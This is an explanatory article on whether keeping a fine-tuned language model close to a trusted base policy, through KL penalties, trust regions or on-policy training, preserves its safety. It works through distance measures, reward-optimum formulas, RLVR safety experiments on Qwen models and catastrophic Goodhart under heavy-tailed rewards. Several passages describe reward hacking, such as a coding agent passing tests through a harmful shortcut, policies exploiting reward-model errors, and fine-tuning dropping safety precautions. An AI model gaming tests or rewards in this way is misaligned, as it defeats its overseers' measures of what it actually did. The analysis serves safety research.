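# Does keeping a fine-tuned policy close to a trusted base policy preserve the base policy's safety?

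## Policies, reference policies and how the distance between them is measured

To build an AI system for a new purpose, developers usually take one they have already tested and train it further. They often penalise or cap the distance between its new behaviour and its old behaviour, partly in the hope that the tested system's safety will carry over. Whether it does depends a good deal on how they measure distance, because different measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders.

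A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A trajectory is one complete run of situations and actions. For a chatbot that is a prompt and a finished response; for an agent that operates a computer it also includes whatever the computer sends back. A language model picks one token at a time, so the probability of a response y to a prompt x is a product:

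π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing policy. The most relevant kind here is reinforcement learning, in which a training program samples responses, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward is nearly always a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. The vetted policy at the start is the reference policy, written π₀, and the result is the fine-tuned policy, π. The trusted policy is the behaviour people actually trust, such as that of careful humans. It may differ from both π and π₀, since the reference policy may only imitate it.

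"Safety" can mean many things, and the meaning best suited to mathematics is a narrow one, a low probability of a specified bad event. B is the set of trajectories that someone has decided count as bad, such as every run in which a coding agent deletes a customer's database. The policy's probability of failure, π(B), is the total probability of the trajectories in B. This definition leaves out any harm that nobody thought to specify, and π(B) depends on which prompts come in. But it makes the safety claim precise enough to be true or false: if π₀(B) is small and π is close to π₀, then π(B) is small.

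### Four distances on one example

Suppose that in some situation the reference policy takes a harmful action with probability 0.01 and a harmless one with probability 0.99, and that fine-tuning changes these to 0.05 and 0.95. This two-outcome example is also relevant to policies with many possible responses, because any bad event divides responses into bad and not bad, and grouping outcomes this way never increases any of the four distances below.

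Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.04.

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In the example, it is 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.99) = 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413 nats.

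The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. The formula averages under the fine-tuned policy, which is the usual choice for a penalty; averaging under the reference policy instead gives 0.0247 nats for the same pair. The two results can differ far more than this. If a reference policy asks for confirmation before 5% of its file deletions and fine-tuning removes the habit altogether, the divergence is ln(1/0.95), about 0.05 nats, when averaged under the fine-tuned policy, but infinite when averaged under the reference policy. A penalty in the usual direction therefore penalises new behaviour heavily and lost behaviour lightly, which is a problem if the lost behaviour was a precaution.

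Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability, this time under the reference policy:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π₀(y) · ( π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 )²

The harmful action became five times as likely, a relative change of 4, so it contributes 0.01 · 4² = 0.16. The harmless action adds 0.0016, for a total of 0.162.

A ratio cap limits how many times more likely any outcome may become. The lowest cap that the pair in the example satisfies is 5.

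The table shows this example alongside two others. The probabilities in the bottom row come from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which uses them to show how badly ratios and TV can disagree.

| Probability of the harmful action, before → after | TV | KL (nats) | χ² | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 → 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.0032 | 0.0064 | 1.08 |
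| 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0413 | 0.162 | 5 |
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0362 | 0.980 | 100 |

TV is the same in the first two rows, even though a harmful action became five times as frequent in one of them. From the second row to the third, the largest ratio rises from 5 to 100 but KL falls slightly, so a developer who watched only KL would judge the third change to be milder than the second.

Pinsker's inequality ties KL to TV:

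TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For the running example the right-hand side is √(0.0413/2) = 0.144. The KL alone therefore shows that no event gained more than 14.4 percentage points of probability, when the true figure was 4. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the inequality holds with KL taken in either direction, and the other direction gives a tighter bound here, 0.111. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that the inequality is loosest when the change is concentrated on a few tokens instead of spread over the vocabulary, which is unfortunately the kind of change that makes a rare failure less rare.

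### From single tokens to whole responses

The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and so is the log-ratio between two policies. Write s_t for the prompt together with all tokens before position t. Averaging the log-ratio first over the next token and then over the text that leads up to it gives the chain rule:

KL of the whole response = Σ over t of E[ KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π₀(· | s_t) ) ]

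where the expectation E runs over the texts s_t that the fine-tuned policy produces. In words, the KL of a response is the expected sum of its per-token KLs. The same holds for an agent acting in an environment. The environment's own probabilities appear in both trajectories' products and cancel from the ratio.

A two-token response shows how the weighting works. Suppose the first token is the running example, with a divergence of 0.0413 nats. At the second token, the policies differ by 0.2 nats if the first token was harmful and agree exactly if it was harmless. The total is 0.0413 + 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.0513 nats. The 0.2 is weighted by 0.05 because that is the fine-tuned policy's probability of producing a harmful first token. If that probability were one in a million, the second term would be almost zero, even if the two policies behaved very differently at that point. Li and colleagues give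 a short proof of this, with KL averaged under the old policy. If the divergence is 1 nat in a context of probability p and zero everywhere else, the total is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. A small total therefore doesn't limit the divergence in any one context.

Some papers report the KL summed over a response, and others report the average per token. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), for example, defines the KL between policies as an average over the situations that the new policy reaches. For a response of a thousand tokens, the two conventions differ by a factor of a thousand. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the sum may be infinite, and other quantities become relevant, such as the mixing time, which is the number of steps before the process's state depends little on where it started.

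There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training programs estimate KL from samples. They generate text from the policy in training, look up the probability that each policy gives to each token, and average the differences of the logarithms. In the running example, a harmful sample contributes +1.61 and a harmless one −0.04. A batch of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no harmful samples, and the estimate is then negative, although true KL never is. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a common alternative that averages π₀/π − ln(π₀/π) − 1 and cannot go below zero. On a batch with no harmful samples, it would give 0.0009 nats, while the true value is 0.0413. An estimate from few samples can therefore miss the rare harmful outcomes that matter to a safety argument.

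### The penalised objective and its optimum

The practice of penalising KL began with *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; presented in 2017). It applied KL control, a method from control theory, to networks that generate melodies and molecules, and measured the penalty from a fixed copy of the pretrained network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which of several texts people prefer.

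Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage varied output and to keep the policy where the reward model was accurate. In their story-continuation tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. Preserving the original model's safety was not one of their reasons. Kwa and colleagues likewise describe the penalty's main purpose in RLHF as limiting the damage from errors in the reward model, which is less than the safety argument requires of it.

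For a given prompt, the objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, the expectation runs over responses y from π, and the coefficient β > 0 sets how much reward must be on offer to justify a given departure from the reference policy. The best policy has an exact formula, and the derivation takes three steps. First, write the KL out as an expectation and take −β outside:

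−β · E[ ln π(y) − ln π₀(y) − r(y)/β ]

Second, notice that the last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Those products do not add up to 1 over all responses, so let Z be their sum and define a proper distribution

q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Third, substitute q into the objective, which becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at its best when the KL is zero, which happens only when π equals q. So the optimum is the reference policy with every response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled to sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring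 response, or on several if they tie, even when the reward is a perfect measure of what people want.

In the two-action example, suppose that a faulty reward function assigns 1 to the harmful action and 0 to the harmless one. With β = 0.606, the optimal policy gives the harmful action a probability of 0.05, the same as the fine-tuned policy in the running example. With β = 0.1, the odds of the harmful action grow by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000, and its probability rises from 1% to 99.6%. That policy lies 4.56 nats from the reference policy. The penalty has the same form in both cases, but its effect depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward. An action with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero for any β, but in practice language models give every token a nonzero probability.

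Developers can also fix a KL budget, which is a limit on the response's total KL, and set β to meet it. Ziegler and colleagues used a soft version of this in some of their experiments, adjusting β by at most 2% at a time until the measured KL settled near a target. For continuations of 24 tokens, the targets were 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful sentiment. The second target is about 0.4 nats per token, ten times the divergence in the running example.

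The formula describes the policy that training would reach if it fully optimized the objective. Real runs stop earlier, and the policy need not move steadily from π₀ to q. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a single-prompt case in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Plain gradient training then makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers, while the average reward rises throughout. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-optimal reward pulls back strongly only after the best response has become rare.

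### Fixed references, trust regions and weights

The penalty above keeps π₀ fixed throughout training, so it measures the policy's total distance from π₀.

A trust region is a limit on how far one training update may move the policy from the policy just before it. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known version. The limit is needed because the estimate of how to improve the policy comes from samples the current policy produced, and it becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away. The paper proves that the true expected reward is at least the estimated reward minus a constant times the largest KL over all situations, so an update that improves this lower bound cannot make the expected reward worse. Checking every situation was impractical, so the working algorithm limits the average KL instead. The guarantee concerns the reward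 used in training, so if that reward is a faulty proxy, a trust region makes progress on the proxy steadier.

The most widely used successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), drops the explicit KL limit. Instead, it removes the incentive to push a sampled token's probability ratio further once the ratio leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. This is much weaker than a cap on every outcome's ratio. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.808, which is within the band. But the combined probability of the remaining tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so at least one of them has become at least 20 times as likely.

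A single run can use both a fixed anchor and a trust region. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained with PPO on a reward that included the KL penalty. Published descriptions blur the distinction. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a trust region as a penalty toward "a fixed reference policy" but then gives the previous policy as a typical choice of reference. Other developers keep the KL penalty but change the reference policy during training. In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA periodically replaced it with a recent snapshot of the policy being trained, because the KL term had begun to dominate and progress was stalling.

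If each stage reaches its optimum and a reset makes that optimum the next stage's reference, the reweighting formula gives the policy after k stages as π₀ times exp(k · reward/β), rescaled. This is the optimum of a single stage with the penalty cut to β/k. With the faulty reward and β = 0.606, the probability of the harmful action rises from 0.01 to 0.05, 0.22, 0.59 and 0.88 over four stages, even though each stage has the same penalty toward its own reference policy. Huang and colleagues recommend resets because many short, strongly penalised stages can reach the highest reward wherever it lies, but this is a drawback for someone who wants to preserve the original model's safety.

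Penalizing distance from a fixed reference policy has also become less common. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert reports that the 2026 recipes for the Chinese GLM-5 and Kimi models have no KL penalty toward a reference policy. In a recipe for command-line agents that he worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team left it out. Many developers now control drift from the policy that generated the latest samples instead. Lambert cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to settle near the starting policy even without a penalty, but this tendency doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay close.

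These distances all compare the probabilities of actions, so weights matter only through the probabilities they produce. Relabelling a network's internal units changes its list of weights a great deal but leaves its policy the same. A tiny numerical difference, however, can change a policy sharply. Li and colleagues describe this in models that route each token to one of several subnetworks, where such a difference can change the routing and reduce a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. Even identical weights can produce different policies, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model round their arithmetic differently. Qi and colleagues tested whether this matters by training a small reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Training stayed stable when they measured the trust region from the probabilities that had generated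 the samples. When they used probabilities that the training software recomputed with the same weights, the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities grew and performance collapsed.

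## The case that staying close preserves safety

A fine-tuned policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy can't do anything that the reference policy has zero probability of doing. This is the simplest reason to expect it to inherit the reference policy's safety. But language models give every string of tokens some probability, so the argument needs a second step.

Second, training under a KL penalty only reweights behaviour the vetted policy already had. Under the reweighting formula, two responses with equal rewards keep the relative frequency they had before. If the original model nearly always solved problems by honest means, the fine-tuned model should too, unless dishonest means get higher rewards. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a related result in a simplified model, where reinforcement learning amplifies every base-model strategy that works on the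 training problems, while training on written demonstrations reinforces only the demonstrated strategies.

The argument is strongest when the reward is pass or fail. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on success, which is the distribution you get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every failed response. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p on a prompt, discarding failures makes each remaining response 1/p times as likely. With p = 0.4, no response becomes more than 2.5 times as likely, and the KL is ln 2.5 = 0.92 nats. The 2.5 limit also holds for every larger β. A KL budget of 0.92 nats would not guarantee this limit by itself, because it would allow a rare failure to become much more than 2.5 times as likely.

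On hard prompts, the limit on how much more likely a response can become is loose. If the reference policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a response can become up to a thousand times as likely. The limit also assumes that training reaches the optimum. Dymetman argues that when a network cannot represent the conditioned policy exactly, lowering β tends to concentrate the network on a handful of correct answers, because a slightly higher success rate then outweighs any divergence from the reference policy.

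### A formula for the change in safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, turned the reweighting argument into a theorem about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards each answer with 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. They model a response as a choice among finitely many token paths, roughly the different ways to approach an answer. On a given prompt, path r succeeds with probability g(r) and produces a safe response with probability s(r). They assume that training changes how often the policy takes each path, but not g(r) or s(r).

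Write w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and let E₀ be the average under the reference policy. The optimal policy takes path r with probability π₀(r) · w(r) / E₀[w], so its expected safety is

E*[s] = E₀[s · w] / E₀[w]

By the definition of covariance, E₀[s · w] = E₀[s] · E₀[w] + Cov₀(s, w). Substituting this and subtracting E₀[s] from both sides gives

E*[s] − E₀[s] = Cov₀(s, w) / E₀[w]

Cho and colleagues state the result as an upper bound, but their proof shows that it is an equality. Safety falls if the paths that succeed more often tend to be less safe, and rises if they tend to be safer.

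Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. Under the reference policy, it fails harmlessly 60% of the time, fixes the bug 39% of the time, and passes through a harmful shortcut 1% of the time. With β = 0.5, w is 1 for failures and e² ≈ 7.39 for passes, with a mean of 3.56. The covariance between w and safety is −0.0383, so safety changes by −0.0383/3.56 ≈ −0.0108, and harmful runs rise from 1% to about 2.1%. Lowering β further can raise them to at most 2.5%.

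Now suppose the harmful runs pass 40% of the time, as often as the harmless ones. The covariance is zero, and harmful runs stay at 1% for every β, however far the policy moves in other respects. The zero-drift result is that optimal training does not change the safety rate if success and safety are independent under the reference policy.

Independence is an assumption, and it is more plausible for some tasks than others. A harmful answer is unlikely to help with a sum, but an agent might pass a test by cheating. Cho and colleagues expect independence when the reward is well designed, for example when it is zero outside the target task. If every answer to a request for a poison recipe gets zero reward, then w is constant on that prompt and the covariance is zero. But this treats each prompt as a separate optimisation problem. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on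 algebra can change its answers to poison requests even where the formula predicts no change.

For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case bound. Let ρ be the ratio π*/π₀. The change in safety is E₀[(ρ − 1) · s], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √(E₀[(ρ − 1)²] · E₀[s²]). The first factor is the chi-squared divergence and the second is at most 1, so

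|E*[s] − E₀[s]| ≤ √χ²(π* ‖ π₀)

The bound is correct but very loose. In the coding example, χ² is 0.775, so the bound allows safety to fall by up to 88 percentage points, but safety actually falls by 1.1. Because ρ − 1 averages to zero, we can subtract the mean of s before applying the inequality. This multiplies the bound by the standard deviation of s, lowering it to 8.8 points. Cho and colleagues' version is uninformative once χ² reaches 1. For the reference policy conditioned on success, χ² is 1/p − 1, so their version is uninformative for every prompt that the reference policy solves half the time or less.

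### The Qwen experiments

Cho and colleagues tested their prediction on six RLVR models built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. They trained three and took the other three from public releases. For comparison, they used OpenThinker and s1.1, two public models that other groups had made from the 32B model by supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate given answers). Every model answered harmful prompts from five datasets: 178 on hate speech, 40 on controversial topics, 100 on physical safety, 100 general harmful questions, and 1,000 varied adversarial requests from I-BeaverTails. One classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

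On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 0.032 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.041), while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.2475 (0.227 to 0.267). The harmfulness score barely changed under RLVR (−0.019) and rose by 0.828 under supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning without the usual loss of safety.

The separate results are less reassuring. The table below pools the five datasets for each model, weighting each dataset by its number of prompts. This weighting reproduces both published averages.

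| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers, before → after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.5% → 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% | +2.6 |
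| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% | +34.3 |

The whole average improvement comes from one starting model, which gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before fine-tuning and so was hardly a vetted reference policy. The other four RLVR models all became somewhat more harmful, and the one that started out safest had the largest increase. On I-BeaverTails alone, the 32B model's harmful rate rose from 0.099 to 0.157, with standard errors of about 0.01, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the increase. Cho and colleagues tested only whether the pooled average rose, which cannot detect increases in some models when decreases in others cancel them out.

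RLVR still did far less damage to the 32B model than supervised fine-tuning did, but the KL penalty probably contributed little to that difference. Cho and colleagues list the penalty's coefficient, β, as 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. At 0.001, the reward for one extra correct answer offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of divergence. Conditioning the reference policy on success produces a divergence of ln(1/p) nats, where p is its success rate. That is only 6.9 nats even for a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, so the penalty would hardly have discouraged anything that raised the success rate. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, so the formula for the optimum may not describe the models they tested, and they report no measured KL for any of them.

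A simpler explanation is that the 32B model learned very little. Its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 13.3% to 16.7% on the harder AIME 2024, or about one more problem in thirty. OpenThinker reached 60.0% on AIME and s1.1 reached 53.3%. Those models had changed much more, and they had learned from long written solutions, whereas the RLVR model had only problems with checkable answers.

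A fair comparison would use supervised fine-tuning on the same mathematics, but the evidence on how such training affects safety conflicts. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised training on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, weakened refusals in all 21 runs that adjusted only a small set of added weights. Training on task data, such as the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, mostly left refusals intact, except in one 13B model, where harmful compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in both models it tested, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some of the gap that Cho and colleagues attribute to the training method may therefore come from the data.

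### Staying close without a penalty

If the penalty was too weak to matter, something else may have kept the RLVR models near their starting points. The leading candidate is on-policy training, in which a policy learns from responses it has just produced. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that had no KL penalty, over dozens of settings. The experiments trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7B robot-control model on picking up a can. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while the supervised models lost a good deal of theirs.

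Their explanation is that on-policy training can reinforce only answers the policy already samples, whereas training on written answers can pull it toward any answer. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, which supervised fine-tuning does not, so they tested the two differences separately. Learning only from the policy's own correct answers worked about as well as the full method. Penalizing wrong answers when training on fixed data did not help.

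Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem for pass/fail rewards. Training by policy gradient, the standard method of reinforcement learning for language models, amounts to repeating two steps: condition the current policy on success, then move to the nearest policy that the model can represent. Under certain conditions, this converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. So on-policy training should find the nearest solution even when β is zero. They acknowledge that the proof requires the set of representable policies to have a geometry that neural networks generally lack. The nearest solution may also be far from the starting policy if that policy rarely succeeds.

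In the same paper, Shenfeld and colleagues also claim that KL predicts forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. They measured KL on the new task, averaging under the reference policy, a direction that penalises lost behaviour heavily. They first took a small network that had learned to label digits and clothing, and trained it further to tell even digits from odd. A curve fitted to KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL in the usual direction explained 93%, total variation distance 80%, and no measure of weight change more than 58%. For the language models, KL explained 71%.

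Their most persuasive test used the digit task, where they could calculate which set of correct labels lay closest to the original network's own outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that distance from the original network matters more than the algorithm, at least in a three-layer network.

None of this measured safety directly. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, came closer by including two safety test sets among the tasks that their models were supposed to retain. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores on the other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO, a common form of on-policy reinforcement learning, caused no average drop and improved performance on the new task more. Models trained with GRPO also forgot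 about equally little with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. This supports the suspicion that something other than the penalty protected Cho and colleagues' models.

Chen and colleagues, however, found a much weaker link between KL and forgetting. The correlation across models, methods and tasks was 0.52, so KL accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. One 1.5B Qwen model moved 34.9 nats from the base while learning arithmetic puzzles with GRPO and lost 0.9 points on other tasks. Another copy moved only 3.0 nats in supervised training on general knowledge and lost 14.0 points. The KLs come from different tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but a developer who used KL to gauge safety would have judged the first model riskier, even though it lost less.

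The second copy also poses another problem for the theory. It had learned from the starting model's own correct answers, so its training target was the reference policy conditioned on success, which is supposed to be the nearest solution, yet it still forgot. The size of the training steps may explain this. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) repeated the Llama experiment using supervised fine-tuning with different settings, and matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1 point but preserved 9 more points of earlier ability. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate and found that the model learned too little, but smaller batches allow more updates from the same data. Joshi and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is not necessary for retention.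 Two of the nine categories in their main retention suite concern safety, but their headline results average all nine, so those results could also obscure a loss of safety.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that contradicts the KL account. The reinforcement-learning model was further from the base model in KL than the supervised model was, yet it kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the base model had relied on for the task, while the supervised model kept 52%. The study covered only one 3B model, and reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods.

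Models can also lose behaviours during on-policy training. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, found that Qwen3 base models trained with GRPO on general prompts alone were substantially less safe than those whose GRPO training included safety data and safety rewards. This comparison does not show that the general-only models became less safe than they were before GRPO, because the models they were compared with had received safety training.

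Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) identify a possible mechanism for such losses in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. As the policy changes, so do the responses it learns from, even when the prompts stay fixed. They saved the successful responses from GRPO runs without a KL penalty and used them for supervised training, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six settings. In the worst, a 3B Llama model on coding, accuracy ended 12.4 points below the best it had reached on each problem with the original order, compared with 4.3 points with shuffled data. If a policy stops producing a good response altogether, on-policy training can no longer reinforce that response and cannot easily bring it back. The same could happen to a safety precaution that the reference policy took only occasionally and that never increased the reward.

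## The case that a small distance can buy a large reward error

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay tiny even when one very rare response becomes thousands of times more likely. If the reward function badly overrates that response, the policy gains a large reward while staying close to the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

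They write the proxy reward U as true utility V plus an error X, and ask how fast the probability of a very large error falls off under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

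Their first four theorems are:

1. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference distribution, then for any target M and any KL allowance ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a divergence below ε.
2. If the reward is light-tailed, a bounded KL allows only a bounded mean, and the gain goes to zero as the KL does.
3. The first theorem also holds for language-model policies.
4. If error and utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β goes to zero.

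The formal statement of the fourth theorem omits the independence assumption, but the discussion makes clear that the result needs it. The third theorem follows from the first by multiplying each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. The KL divergence between the two policies' response distributions then equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions, and the new response probabilities determine the next-token probabilities. This works for language models because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

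### Moving a sliver of probability into the tail

To prove the first theorem, Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t, raise the total probability of rewards above t to c/t for some constant c, and scale down all other probabilities by the same factor. Each response in the tail has a reward of at least t, so the mean reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the base policy is about (c/t) · ln((c/t) / P(X > t)) nats. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

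Suppose P(X > t) = 1/t² for every t above 1. Rewards above t then average 2t. Raising their probability from 1/t² to 1/t raises the tail's contribution to the mean from 2/t to 2, and the KL is

(1/t) · ln t − (1 − 1/t) · ln(1 + 1/t) ≈ (ln t − 1)/t

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before → after | Gain in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ → 10⁻⁴ | 2.00 | 0.0008 |
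| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ → 10⁻⁸ | 2.00 | 0.0000002 |

The gain can be arbitrarily large. Raising the probability of a reward above 100 million to five in a million adds about 1,000 to the mean, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.0001 nats. But chi-squared divergence stays near 1 in all three rows, which is one reason some researchers prefer it as a penalty.

With an exponential tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), the same change adds about 1 to the mean reward and requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat at any large t. Raising t doesn't reduce the divergence needed for that gain, because −log P(X > t) grows as fast as t.

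When the reward is heavy-tailed, no optimal policy exists, however large β is. The reweighting formula for the optimal policy divides by Z, the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy, and that average is infinite. For any policy, there is another further into the tail that scores higher.

True utility barely changes in these examples because the policy barely changes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed rewards that also applies to utility. If V has mean μ and standard deviation σ under the reference policy, then for any policy within K nats and any a > 0,

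a · (E[V] − μ) ≤ K + a²σ²/2

Dividing by a and choosing a = √(2K)/σ shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). This bound is 0.04 standard deviations at t = 10,000 and 0.0006 at t = 100 million. The same argument limits how far utility can fall. So the policy in the example collects a huge reward but is on average about as good as the reference policy, and "catastrophic" here refers to that lack of improvement.

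This is reassuring about safety only if harm is light-tailed too. If the reference policy has a tiny chance of causing enormous losses, and the size of those losses is heavy-tailed, then applying the same construction to harm instead of reward gives policies with arbitrarily large expected harm and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. The assumption that utility is light-tailed excludes this case.

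The result is the opposite when the error X is light-tailed and independent of true utility V under the reference policy. The reweighting factor for the proxy U is then exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, which ends up as it would if the reward had no error. When V and X are both normal with standard deviation 1 and β = 1, the average proxy reward rises by 2, average true utility rises by 1, and the KL is 1 nat. Half of the proxy's gain is spurious, but further optimisation never reverses the gain in true utility.

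### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. The OpenAssistant model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but its scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat also looked approximately normal. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

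Sampling provides little information about the far tail. In the second row of the table, the responses that matter have a one-in-a-hundred-million probability under the reference policy, so a sample of 16,000 would almost certainly contain none. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best ones scored only a few points above average and were extraordinarily unlikely under Llama. A policy that produced such a sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. For the same KL, a policy could instead produce only the top-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's ordinary responses. The search result is good evidence against an easy exploit of this kind in Starling, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

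In a later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of a small reward model's scores to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept each score's sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes extreme scores far more influential. They then trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on the transformed scores with a KL penalty. As KL grew, the policy's scores from a stronger reward model, used as a stand-in for true quality, rose and then fell sharply. This pattern was much less apparent with the untransformed reward.

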